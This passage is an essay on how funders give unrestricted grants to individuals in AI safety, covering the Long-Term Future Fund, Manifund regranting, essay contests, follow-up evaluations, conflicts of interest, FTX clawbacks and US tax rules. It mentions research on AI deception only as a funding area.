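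Fields Medal winners are a less encouraging comparison. The medal goes to two to four mathematicians under 40 every four years and comes with only about 15,000 Canadian dollars, but winners no longer have to prove themselves to anyone. In *Prizes and Productivity*, Borjas and Doran (2015) compared winners with similarly brilliant contenders who didn't get the medal. The two groups published at similar rates until the year of the award, but then the winners' output fell relative to the contenders'.

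The winners published less partly because they began to study unfamiliar topics, which took time to learn. A supporter of funding people could call this a success, because the survey of Fast Grants recipients suggests that many scientists would like to do the same. A critic could answer that mathematics lost papers from some of its most capable people and got nothing certain in exchange. Counting papers can't settle that argument, since one good idea in a new field may be worth dozens of routine results.

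The Fields Medal isn't a research grant, and most winners already had secure jobs. It also brings invitations and other distractions that an unrestricted grant wouldn't. Still, Borjas and Doran give funders a reason to doubt that more security always produces more work. Howard Hughes investigators had to win a renewal, whereas Fields medallists keep the medal for life. Both results would make sense if freedom worked best when someone would eventually judge the work, but two studies of such different fields can't establish this.

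### Individual grants from the Long-Term Future Fund

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) has been one of the main sources of money for individuals in AI safety. It accepts applications all year and makes grants smaller than most large funders will consider. Applicants describe what they want to do, so the grants are not strictly unrestricted. But many pay for someone's time to retrain or do independent research, with no specific result that the fund could buy.

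In a late 2024 appeal for more donations, the fund estimated that $1 million pays for about ten person-years at a typical stipend of $100,000. Split equally between training and research, that sum would support five to ten people changing careers and two to five full-time independent researchers. The fund considered this the minimum useful scale.

LTFF's main claim of success is that its grants played a sizeable part in starting the careers of many people now working productively on existential risk (threats to humanity's survival). It invites readers to think of junior people they respect in the field and search for their names together with the fund's. That search would probably turn up some impressive careers, but it would miss people who received a grant and left the field a year later, because readers would search only for people they already admire. A better test would compare applicants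 the fund narrowly accepted with those it narrowly rejected, based on what they were doing a few years later.

The fund acknowledges that the experience of being a grantee "can often be quite poor", and that trainees probably benefit from mentors and the structure of an organisation. It expected to support fewer people at the very start of their careers and more who had some training or were moving from a successful career elsewhere. More than two-thirds of the participants in a typical intake of MATS, a research training programme, apply to the fund for money. The fund can judge their recent work there, and their mentors can describe how they worked.

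Many people in AI safety believe that most researchers do worse work alone than in an organisation. Some defenders of independent research accept that organisations get more reliable output from the people they hire, but think much of it goes in the wrong direction. They point to safety researchers who joined AI companies and ended up making models more capable. LTFF also worries that, because these companies pay for a large fraction of technical safety research, someone who hopes for a job at one may hesitate to criticise it. A stipend from elsewhere gives a critic more freedom while it lasts.

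### What has regranting achieved?

Regranting extends trust in people to grantmaking by giving individuals, called regrantors, budgets to make grants. Manifund has run such a programme for AI safety every year since 2023. According to Manifund's *Where regrantors give*, its 22 regrantors have made 331 grants to 201 projects, worth $5.1 million in total. The average grant is about $15,000, which hardly justifies a long investigation by a professional.

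In its appeal for money for 2026, Manifund presented the grants it considers its best:

| Recipient | Amount and date | What happened later |
|---|---|---|
| Timaeus, a research group | $143,000, August 2023 | Merged with Resolution, which received $160 million |
| Rob Long, a researcher on AI consciousness | $7,200, October 2023 | Founded Eleos AI, which has raised more than $2 million |
| Joseph Bloom, an independent researcher | $25,000, July 2023 | Released widely used interpretability software and joined the UK's AI Security Institute |
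| Neuronpedia, an interpretability project | $2,500, July 2023 | Built tools that Google DeepMind and Anthropic use |
| A benchmark for hazardous knowledge | $190,000, January 2024 | Became the standard test in research on making models forget such knowledge |
| ChinaTalk, a publication on China and technology | $38,000, 2023 to 2024 | Grew from a part-time operation to five full-time staff |
| Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception | $335,000, late 2023 | Grew from eight people to about 40 |

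The grant to Long shows what a regrantor can add. Long wanted to ask AI companies for a desk and access to their models so that he could study whether AI systems might be conscious, but he wasn't sure he should ask. Joel Becker, the regrantor, thought this hesitation was absurd given Long's expertise, and paid him $7,200 for five weeks of his time so that he could do the research instead of applying for jobs. Eleos AI later carried out a welfare evaluation of Claude Opus 4, and Long called the grant "absolutely clutch". A large foundation would probably not have prioritized such a small request.

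Manifund chose these examples to attract donors. It also asked a Claude model to rank the grants in hindsight, and its list included the model's top five and the grant ranked eighth. This is a weak check because the model presumably relied on much the same public signs of success. The seven recipients in the table received about $741,000, while regrantors gave away roughly $3.1 million outside the 2025 cycle. A full evaluation would also have to cover the outcomes of the remaining grants.

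An evaluation would also have to consider what the recipients would have done without the money. Manifund admits that its grant to Apollo is less exciting because other funders had already provided $2 million. It makes its boldest claim about Timaeus, whose supposed 53-fold growth would turn the regrantors' $143,000 into $7.6 million. That is more than the programme's whole budget to date, but the calculation has the flaws described in the previous section.

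The table also provides little support for funding individuals. Long and Bloom together received about $32,000, and most of the rest went to groups or to a defined project. The same is true of the latest grants. Four organisations received $765,000 of the $2 million that regrantors gave away in the 2025 cycle, which ran until mid-2026. The largest sum, $365,000, went to Forethought, which studies how society might handle superintelligent AI.

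One regrantor, Marius Hobbhahn, wanted to fund individuals studying scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues its own goals. He gave $25,000, about half his remaining budget, to Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the discussion site LessWrong and the Lighthaven venue. He acknowledged that this fell outside his intended category but thought Lighthaven was worth supporting. Some regrantors funded particular people. An independent researcher known as thebes received about $21,000 for "model tinkering", and Becker gave $38,000 to support one person's career in general. These grants are too recent to judge.

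Manifund argues that many people's first $100,000 of grants will do more good than a professional grantmaker's last $100,000. Everyone knows of a few excellent opportunities through friends or work, while a professional who has already funded the obvious ones must search for less obvious ones. This is a good argument for giving small budgets to many people, but it doesn't imply that they would do as well with ten times as much.

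Small budgets also limit how far regranting can replace grantmakers. For a $5 million programme, Manifund suggests starting budgets of $200,000 for 15 proven regrantors and $50,000 for 20 others. That is $4 million for 35 people, or about $114,000 each. With that average budget, it would take around 260 regrantors to distribute the $30 million that Luke Muehlhauser expected one new hire at Coefficient Giving to direct in a year. Regranting therefore looks most useful for finding people early, when they need thousands of dollars and large funders haven't heard of them.

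### How can a funder find people it doesn't know?

A contest can introduce a funder to strangers. Dwarkesh Patel ran his essay prize partly to hire a research collaborator, and it attracted more than 600 entries for $20,000 in prizes. Entries were limited to 1,000 words, so reading them all would take up to about 40 hours, a reasonable amount of time to see how 600 people think about questions the employer cares about.

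But some of the winners could have been found without a contest. Jassi Pannu, who came first, was an assistant professor at Johns Hopkins University. Ege Erdil, who came second, had co-founded a company that builds training environments for AI agents. Only Michael Li, who came third, was a student. People with good jobs may enter a contest because they enjoy the argument and have no interest in collaborating. Patel doesn't appear to have announced whether he hired anyone.

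An essay is also weaker evidence about its author than it used to be. Patel allowed entrants to use language models, and at least one reader suspected that a model had written one of the winning essays. A funder that wants to know how someone thinks could use essays to pick 20 people and then talk to them. It could then pay the most promising few for a month of ordinary work before offering anyone a long grant.

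Austin Chen thinks contests are reasonable for writing because it is easy to judge, but he thinks effective altruism's record with them is terrible. In his reply to *Notes on Patronage*, he says that a contest for new causes produced nothing good and that a judge wrote the best entry in a fiction contest. As he remembers it, the best criticisms in another contest weren't really submitted for the prize. He admits that he may prefer writers he already liked.

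He then ran a contest himself, the Manifund Essay Prize, which promised $500 and a bonus to the winner in each of three categories. He liked the entries enough to honour 12 of them. Manifund's *Twelve essays we liked on EA funding, SF fieldbuilding, and decision-relevant forecasting* mentions that Sophie Kim and Ady Mehta had published their second-placed essay before he announced the competition, so the prize can't have caused them to write it, though it did bring their work to a funder's attention. That may be enough for a talent search, since the funder wants to find capable people and can pay for their next piece of work.

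Austin Chen believes much great writing never appears because the people who could produce it have more valuable things to do. His example of a solution is Open Philanthropy, which in effect paid the philosopher Joe Carlsmith to write. Somebody like Carlsmith is more likely to respond to a personal invitation and a salary than to a small chance of winning a bigger prize, so increasing the prize wouldn't necessarily attract the best people. Regrantors sometimes invite applications too. Neel Nanda, a researcher who gave Forethought $200,000, says he asked it to apply.

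Invitations reach only people whom the funder or its friends have heard of. An open contest costs little and may find people they don't know, but busy people ignore it. A funder could sensibly use both, and judge the contest by how many entrants the funder later wants to support as well as by the quality of the winning essays.

### Should the person who carries out a plan also choose it?

Evan Miyazono, who runs the nonprofit Atlas Computing, won first place in one category of the Manifund prize by arguing against the slogan "fund people not projects". He argues that strategy and execution are "two largely non-overlapping skillsets", which different people can supply. His argument contradicts the assumption behind unrestricted grants that people who do excellent work will also choose excellent problems.

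His reason is that people see problems in terms of the tools they know. Venture capitalists assume a start-up can solve a problem, policymakers think of laws and agencies, and researchers look for research projects. Problems that need several of these approaches at once go unsolved. If he is right, a funder that gives ten excellent researchers complete freedom will get ten research projects, even if the field most needs someone to write a technical standard and persuade companies to adopt it.

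Whether unrestricted grants work better than assigned plans depends on how many capable people are also good at choosing problems, and on how much a plan loses when its author hands it to someone else. Suppose a funder has found ten people who can carry out almost any plan, but only two of them are good at choosing problems. With unrestricted grants, two will do something valuable. If the funder instead gives all ten a well-chosen plan, and half of them lose interest or misunderstand it, five will. But if seven of the ten choose problems well, unrestricted grants are better. Nobody seems to have measured either factor in AI safety.

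Miyazono himself is unsure whether a handover can work. He notes that Sam Altman of OpenAI thinks it can't, but suggests that projects for the public good may differ from start-ups. A founder who invented a plan knows why each part is there and what to change when it fails. Someone hired to carry it out has to learn this, and may also care less about another person's idea.

The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, separates proposing a project from running it. Its Launch Sequence, an open call for projects that prepare the world for advanced AI, accepts ideas from people who don't intend to carry them out. It pays $1,000 for an idea it publishes and $10,000 for a full proposal. Staff help the author develop the plan, introduce it to philanthropic funders and search for someone to lead it, after which the author can leave the project. Atlas Computing prefers to employ people full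 time to find neglected problems and work out what solving them would require.

Both arrangements let a funder pay a good strategist without asking whether that person can manage staff, and let a good manager apply without inventing a project. But funders may find it easier to get ideas than leaders. Coefficient Giving already lacks applicants for most of the projects it would like to support, so an extra $10,000 proposal is of little use unless someone finds a leader for it.

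The case for letting the recipient choose what to work on is strongest in exploratory research, where each result changes what is worth trying next and nobody else could write the plan in advance. It is much weaker for something like a training course, because a funder can describe the course, replace a director who leaves and expect the work to continue.

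## How can unrestricted money to individuals be held to account?

When a funder gives a researcher $60,000 with no project attached, people can still ask whether she worked, whether the work was good and whether the funder chose her fairly. The funder gives up most checks on whether she worked, so accountability depends more on judging the results afterwards and on choosing people fairly.

### Does anyone check that recipients work?

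Coefficient Giving's career grants show how closely a funder can track a person's time. The programme pays individuals for study, unpaid internships and periods of exploration, especially those related to AI and biological risks. Someone who takes a full-time job before the grant ends normally has to return a proportional share of the money, under rules that date from when Coefficient was called Open Philanthropy. Someone who takes part-time paid work gets an extra week to complete the grant for every 40 hours worked, but no extra money. In the organisation's example, a person with $30,000 for six months of study who works 20 hours a week in the last two months must study for a seventh month or return $5,000.

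The programme is less strict about what people do with those hours. Coefficient Giving's *Career development and transition funding* describes the case of Bryce Cai, who planned to spend his grant on introductory AI safety projects. When SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, offered him an internship, Coefficient let him drop the plan, and he now works at SecureBio full time. An unrestricted grant would have given him little extra freedom to change direction, and the main difference would have been that nobody counted his hours.

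Trusting grant recipients to use their time well needn't be expensive. Manifund's regrantors make grants of roughly $15,000 on average. If one in ten recipients of a grant that size did no work, the funder would lose an average of $1,500 per grant. Spending fifteen hours checking each grant, at $100 an hour, would cost the same amount, even if it prevented the entire loss.

That calculation changes if easy money attracts people who never meant to do the work. *The funding conversation we left unfinished*, a post written before Anthropic's stock market listing, describes the months before FTX collapsed, when effective altruists suddenly had a lot more money to give away. It quotes an April 2022 complaint that people were boasting online about winning grants by pretending to care about a cause, and that groups had formed to share ways of gaming applications. The complaint singled out the Atlas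 Fellowship, which offered an unconditional $50,000 scholarship. If half of recipients were pretending, the funder would pay twice as much for each person who did the work. But much of the complaint was hearsay, and nobody seems to have counted the cases.

One commenter on the post suggested funding only people who can show "proof of novel work", meaning they have already done something useful on a problem that others hadn't done. Such work is harder to fake than enthusiasm, but requiring it favours applicants who could afford to work unpaid first.

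### What became of past recipients?

Very few people have followed up grants to individuals in AI safety. Sempere (2021), in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, examined 23 grants that LTFF made in late 2018 and early 2019. By the time of his review, recipients had had at least two years to produce something. Most of his evidence came from brief searches of Google, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum.

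| Outcome | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Less successful than hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Too little information | 6 | $287,900 |

Eleven of the 23 grants, or 48%, did at least as well as expected, and they received 41% of the money. Sempere gives a success rate of 30% to 40%, which he found intuitively disappointing, though he thought it might mean the fund was taking the right amount of risk. If all six unclear grants also did as well as expected, the 48% would rise to 74%. That is unlikely but can't be ruled out, because when he followed up on some of the grants, he found that some recipients had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find.

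The individual verdicts are also uncertain. Sempere rated a grant to the YouTuber Robert Miles as more successful than expected because his average views per video rose from about 20,000 to 107,000, but added that the grant's value depends on whether the videos produce researchers, donors or wider change. He judged a grant for a community centre in Moscow largely on the organiser's account. He left out five further grants because of a perceived conflict of interest, which is hard to avoid when people in a small field evaluate each other.

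His most useful finding is that people with prior experience of the work they proposed did significantly better. This is only suggestive because there were so few grants, but it supports judging people on their record and being cautious about large gifts to beginners.

A former MATS participant later gave a less favourable account. The participant had met many people with LTFF grants for retraining, and many in the same MATS group had received grants to continue their research afterwards. The participant's impression was that little had come of the post-MATS grants and that neither kind had yet produced research that changed the field. The participant admitted to having no statistics, and would also notice a famous paper more easily than a dozen people getting useful jobs. The participant still wanted to fund newcomers, but with a higher bar. Another researcher replied that these grants were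 a poor test, because people exploring hard problems need at least two years and fewer required outputs.

Coefficient presents four successful recipients of its career grants. One of them, Alexandra Souly, left a software job at Microsoft, co-wrote a widely used test of whether people can get round a model's safeguards, and joined the UK's AI Security Institute. Another recipient, Cai, estimates what would have happened without the grant, which is less common. He thinks he would have moved into the field several months later. If that is typical, a career grant should get credit for a few extra months of work in the field, not for everything the person goes on to do.

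Coefficient doesn't say there how many people the programme has funded or how many of them still work on these problems. In an earlier update, a team at Open Philanthropy gave its impression of the grantees it had chosen, writing that they "mostly seem to be bringing in promising people".

Other funders have done more. For *Lessons from a Decade of Philanthropy*, Michelson and Gee (2024) went through every annual report from ten years of grants and counted publications, workshops, students supported and money that grantees later raised. Open Society Foundations' *Open Society Scholarship Programs Evaluation Report* (2023) examines whether paying for individuals' education helped to build open societies. AI safety funders could copy both, although neither a count of outputs nor a review of recipients shows what similar people did without a grant.

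A funder could avoid most of the cost of following up by sending every recipient a short automated questionnaire and checking a random sample of the answers. Spending five hours on each of 40 grants out of 200 would cost $20,000 at $100 an hour, which is less than 1% of the money granted if the grants averaged $15,000. That weakens the usual excuse for not following up, which is that small grants don't justify the effort. A funder could also publish only the totals of its verdicts, as Sempere did. He kept most individual verdicts private because a wrong or harsh one could hurt someone who had taken a reasonable risk.

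### Do grants go mainly to friends?

Funders who don't ask for a plan often choose people they know. In *My Grantmaking Strategy for Surviving Superintelligence*, an anonymous regrantor with money from a private donor prefers to fund people after seeing them do good work, even if others write better applications. The regrantor will fund friends and former collaborators, but not partners or anyone who might plausibly become one. The regrantor explains that people who work on the same problem become friends, and that friendship gives the regrantor longer to observe their skill and character.

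That is a good reason to trust a friend's record, but it doesn't help an equally capable stranger. The regrantor also isn't deterred when other funders have rejected someone. A commenter pointed out that a rejection is sometimes evidence of a flaw the regrantor has missed. Regrantors may be especially likely to miss flaws in their friends.

An open call for applications can find good applicants whom a funder's network misses. In 2026 Coefficient Giving invited proposals for programmes that help people find effective careers. It expected most of the good ones to resemble existing effective altruist programmes, but many of the strongest came from organisations well outside the effective altruist network, including several it hadn't known about. These applicants were organisations rather than individuals, and Coefficient's estimates of their value are early, but there is little reason to think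 that networks find individuals more reliably.

One critic of AI safety funders, who used to run grant competitions for homelessness services, wants the funders to publish criteria and score each application. In those competitions, a housing programme could earn up to eight points for providing as many flats as it had promised. The funders could still overrule the scores if they explained why. The critic later led an AI policy group and so has an interest in how these funders decide, but the proposal would make favouritism easier to spot.

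Scoring against detailed criteria suits unrestricted grants less well. These grants have no set output to count, so the funder can score only a person's record, which favours people who already have one. Pretenders can also use the criteria to learn what to imitate. A regrantor could at least publish one sentence about each relationship with a grantee, such as "we wrote a paper together and share an office". This takes almost no effort and lets other people judge the relationship for themselves.

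### Can AI company money pay for criticism of AI companies?

Someone who lives on a single grant depends on the donor more than an organisation with ten donors depends on any one of them. A commenter on *The funding conversation we left unfinished* remembers being reluctant to insult FTX founder Sam Bankman-Fried even after the crash, in case he became powerful again. A donor whose fortune is still growing presumably discourages criticism more.

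The money from Anthropic's staff adds a financial conflict of interest. If governments paused the development of advanced AI, as some safety campaigners want, Anthropic's shares would probably lose much of their value. A commenter on *The funding conversation we left unfinished* warned that people might stop arguing for a pause to avoid irritating new donors, and that grantmakers might stop recommending such work even to their other clients. This could happen without anyone ordering it. Other critics compare the situation to a drug company funding the institute that tests its drugs. The institute's independence would be in doubt even if the drugs worked and its researchers were honest.

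Some people think this worry is premature. Very rich donors usually hire their own staff and choose charities directly, so the money may never pass through the effective altruism community. Anthropic's employees also disagree with one another, and some may fund critics. Governments and older foundations could provide an alternative. According to the same comment, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, Coefficient's main donors, have given away their own stake in Anthropic, which may have moved the conflict to whoever received it.

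A common answer is to let independent judges choose recipients using published criteria. For example, if Anthropic employees gave $10 million to a fund with an independent panel, they couldn't block the panel from awarding $60,000 to someone who argues that Anthropic should stop training new models.

It does much less to limit the donors' other forms of influence. Somebody has to appoint the panel and write the criteria, and criteria that reward "technical work on current models" would exclude an advocate of a pause without mentioning her views. The donors can also give their money to another fund next year, and the panel knows it. The recipient may soften her criticism anyway because she hopes to work for an AI company later.

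Open Philanthropy's employees rewarded disagreement when they judged its essay contest. But the winning essays didn't threaten anyone's fortune, while a pause in AI development could cost Anthropic's shareholders many billions. Nobody appears to have compared how often independent panels and donor-run funds support critics of their donors.

The comment on conflicts of interest also recommends that organisations disclose how much of their income comes from people with a large stake in AI, limit that share, and obtain long funding agreements that donors can't easily end. A limit makes little sense for an individual whose whole income is one grant. A donor would protect her better by paying her for several years upfront, as would a second funder who promises to take over if the donor withdraws because of what she says.

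### Who repaid the FTX grants?

Even a grant paid in full at the start may later be reclaimed. After FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, the estate representing its creditors tried to recover some of the money FTX had given away. ABI (2023), relaying a Reuters report, describes university researchers who never received promised money and others who tried to repay grants before anyone could order them to.

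Organisations repaid the largest sums. Effective Ventures, which ran several effective altruist charities, paid the FTX estate about $26.8 million, equal to everything it had received from FTX and its foundation. BERI, a charity that supports research on existential risk, also returned all its FTX money. GiveWell had passed $1.5 million of FTX money to its recommended charities in May 2022. The estate proposed that GiveWell and the organisation that had sent it the money each repay half, less their legal and administrative costs. GiveWell returned $625,000 from its own unrestricted funds in May 2024, which freed the charities from any claim.

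Small recipients had some protection because they were hardly worth suing. At $750 an hour, a plausible rate for a junior bankruptcy lawyer, 40 hours of work would use up a $30,000 grant. According to *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired*, the deadline for new claims passed in November 2024, except against people who had signed an agreement to extend it. Commenters added that other countries may have longer deadlines, such as six years in New Zealand. One small recipient there decided not to worry. Another waited for the US deadline and then donated the whole grant to charity.

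So for two years, someone who had received an unrestricted grant couldn't be certain she could keep the money. Reporting on her work wouldn't have helped, because the problem was the source of the donor's money. A charity between the donor and the recipient can help, since it has lawyers and may be able to repay the money from its reserves, as GiveWell did.

### What does US law require?

US law also gives donors reasons to use an intermediary. A private foundation owes a tax if it pays an individual for travel, study or similar purposes without following a procedure that the IRS has approved in advance. *IRC Section 4945(g) Individual Grants* lists the main conditions. The foundation must choose objectively from a sufficiently large group, and nobody on the selection committee may stand to benefit from the choice. The grant's purpose can be to achieve a specific objective, produce a report,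 or improve someone's scientific, teaching or similar skills, so a foundation can fund a person's development without requiring a finished product.

The foundation must still monitor what the recipient does. The IRS's *Advance approval of private foundation grants* requires a progress report at least once a year, an investigation if reports don't arrive, and a record of any relationship between the recipient and the foundation. A foundation must therefore check that it chose the recipient fairly and that she did what the grant was for, but it doesn't have to judge the quality of her work. If the IRS doesn't object to a proposed procedure within 45 days, the foundation can treat the procedure as approved until it hears otherwise.

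Awards for past achievement have much simpler rules. IRS's *Rev. Rul. 77-380* (1977) considers a foundation that gives a yearly prize for the best investigative journalism and lets the winner spend it freely. That prize needs no advance approval, but it would if the winner had to spend the money on a three-month study trip. A foundation could therefore support an alignment researcher unconditionally by rewarding work she had already published, but this wouldn't help a talented beginner who has no past work to reward.

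Donor-advised funds, which many Anthropic employees are likely to use, face a tighter rule. The United States Code's *Donor Advised Funds* (2023) imposes a 20% tax on any payment from such a fund to an individual. If the fund paid a researcher $50,000, the charity that holds the fund would owe $10,000. A manager who knowingly agreed to the payment would owe another 5%, up to $10,000. A separate 125% tax applies to any substantial benefit that donors direct to themselves or to people related to them. The law exempts grants chosen by a committee that the charity appoints and the donors don't control, under an approved procedure like a foundation's.

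Both kinds of donor can instead pay a public charity that supports individuals, such as a regranting charity or a fiscal sponsor. A fiscal sponsor receives donations on behalf of people or projects that aren't charities themselves. A foundation then avoids the approval rules only if it doesn't reserve the money for a named person and the charity chooses the recipient "completely independently". The foundation may guess who will benefit, but it can't have any agreement, even an unwritten one, that lets it choose the recipient.

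| Route | Main condition |
|---|---|
| Foundation pays for study or research | The IRS approves the procedure, and the recipient reports every year |
| Foundation rewards past work | The award serves a charitable purpose and requires nothing further |
| Donor-advised fund pays a person | The charity holding the fund owes a 20% tax, unless the committee exception applies |
| Foundation pays a regranting charity | The charity chooses the recipient independently |
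| Donor-advised fund pays a public charity | The 20% tax does not apply |

The intermediary adds a second opinion on whether the choice is fair. It also stops a donor from simply claiming a tax deduction for supporting a friend. Someone who gives away her own taxed income is much freer to support a friend.

Winners usually owe income tax on prizes. PolicyRisk's *Prizes and Awards*, a guide to the tax code updated in September 2026, explains that a prize for scientific or similar achievement is exempt only if the winner didn't enter for it, isn't required to do substantial future work, and has the payer send it straight to a charity or a government body. Winners who keep the money therefore owe tax on it. A researcher who wins $100,000 and pays tax at 30% keeps $70,000, so funders should allow for tax when setting the size of a prize. From 2026, payers must report taxable prizes to the IRS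 once a winner has received $2,000 in a year.

### How much freedom do lighter checks cost?

A private donor whom these rules don't bind can still adopt some light form of accountability. Each costs the recipient some freedom.

| Check | What it helps to establish | Cost to the recipient's freedom |
|---|---|---|
| A short public account | Whether she worked | She may favour work that is easy to explain |
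| Renewal based on past work | Whether the work was good | She may choose safe projects as the decision approaches |
| A fixed term | Nothing by itself, but it limits the donor's loss | She has to spend part of the term finding her next income |
| Published reasons for the choice | Whether the choice was fair | She loses some privacy and may feel bound by what the donor expected |
| A lottery among qualified applicants | Whether the final choice was free of favouritism | Very little during the grant, but she can't count on another one |

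Writing a public account of one or two pages takes perhaps a day a year. Recipients should be free to write "I spent eight months on an idea that failed", or they will hide their failures and the accounts will be useless. Anyone studying ways to misuse AI might need to report privately instead.

Renewal is the most demanding of these checks, because someone has to judge the work. It also gives the donor the most power over a critic. Howard Hughes investigators faced a serious review only every few years, which left time for early failures. Some researchers suggest letting experienced colleagues each fund five less established people for two years, talk to them occasionally, and extend the support if their thinking is progressing. Recipients would not have to produce papers on schedule, but they would depend heavily on one mentor's opinion. Having someone else decide on renewal would reduce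 that dependence.

A fixed term with no renewal removes any reason for the recipient to please the donor, but she may try to please her next employer instead. In AI safety, that employer could easily be one of the companies she was free to criticise. Six months of pay after the main grant ends would give her time to look for other work.

When a funder publishes its reasons for a grant, others can criticise its judgement. In April 2019, the Long-Term Future Fund (2019) published its reasons for its grants and explained how it had chosen them through independent votes and discussion. Sempere recalls that readers harshly criticised some of the choices. Such criticism is useful for donors but unpleasant for a recipient who never asked for a public debate about whether she deserved the money. A funder could reduce this harm by publishing its general reasons and conflicts of interest but not its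 doubts about particular people.

A lottery limits favouritism by having judges decide only who qualifies, then picking the winners at random from that group. If 40 of 100 applicants qualify for ten grants, each of the 40 has a 25% chance, and nobody can pass over a qualified critic of the donor's company. Judges can still be unfair when they decide who qualifies, and an outstanding applicant has no better odds than one who barely qualified.

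Only luck separates the winners from the 30 who lost, so the draw also provides a comparison group, which every follow-up so far has lacked. Suppose 60% of winners and 40% of losers are still working on AI safety three years later. With ten winners, that difference could easily be due to chance, but after five similar rounds, with 50 winners and 150 losers, it probably wouldn't be. A fund that turns away dozens of good applicants every year could learn from this method, but a donor who wants to support three friends could not.
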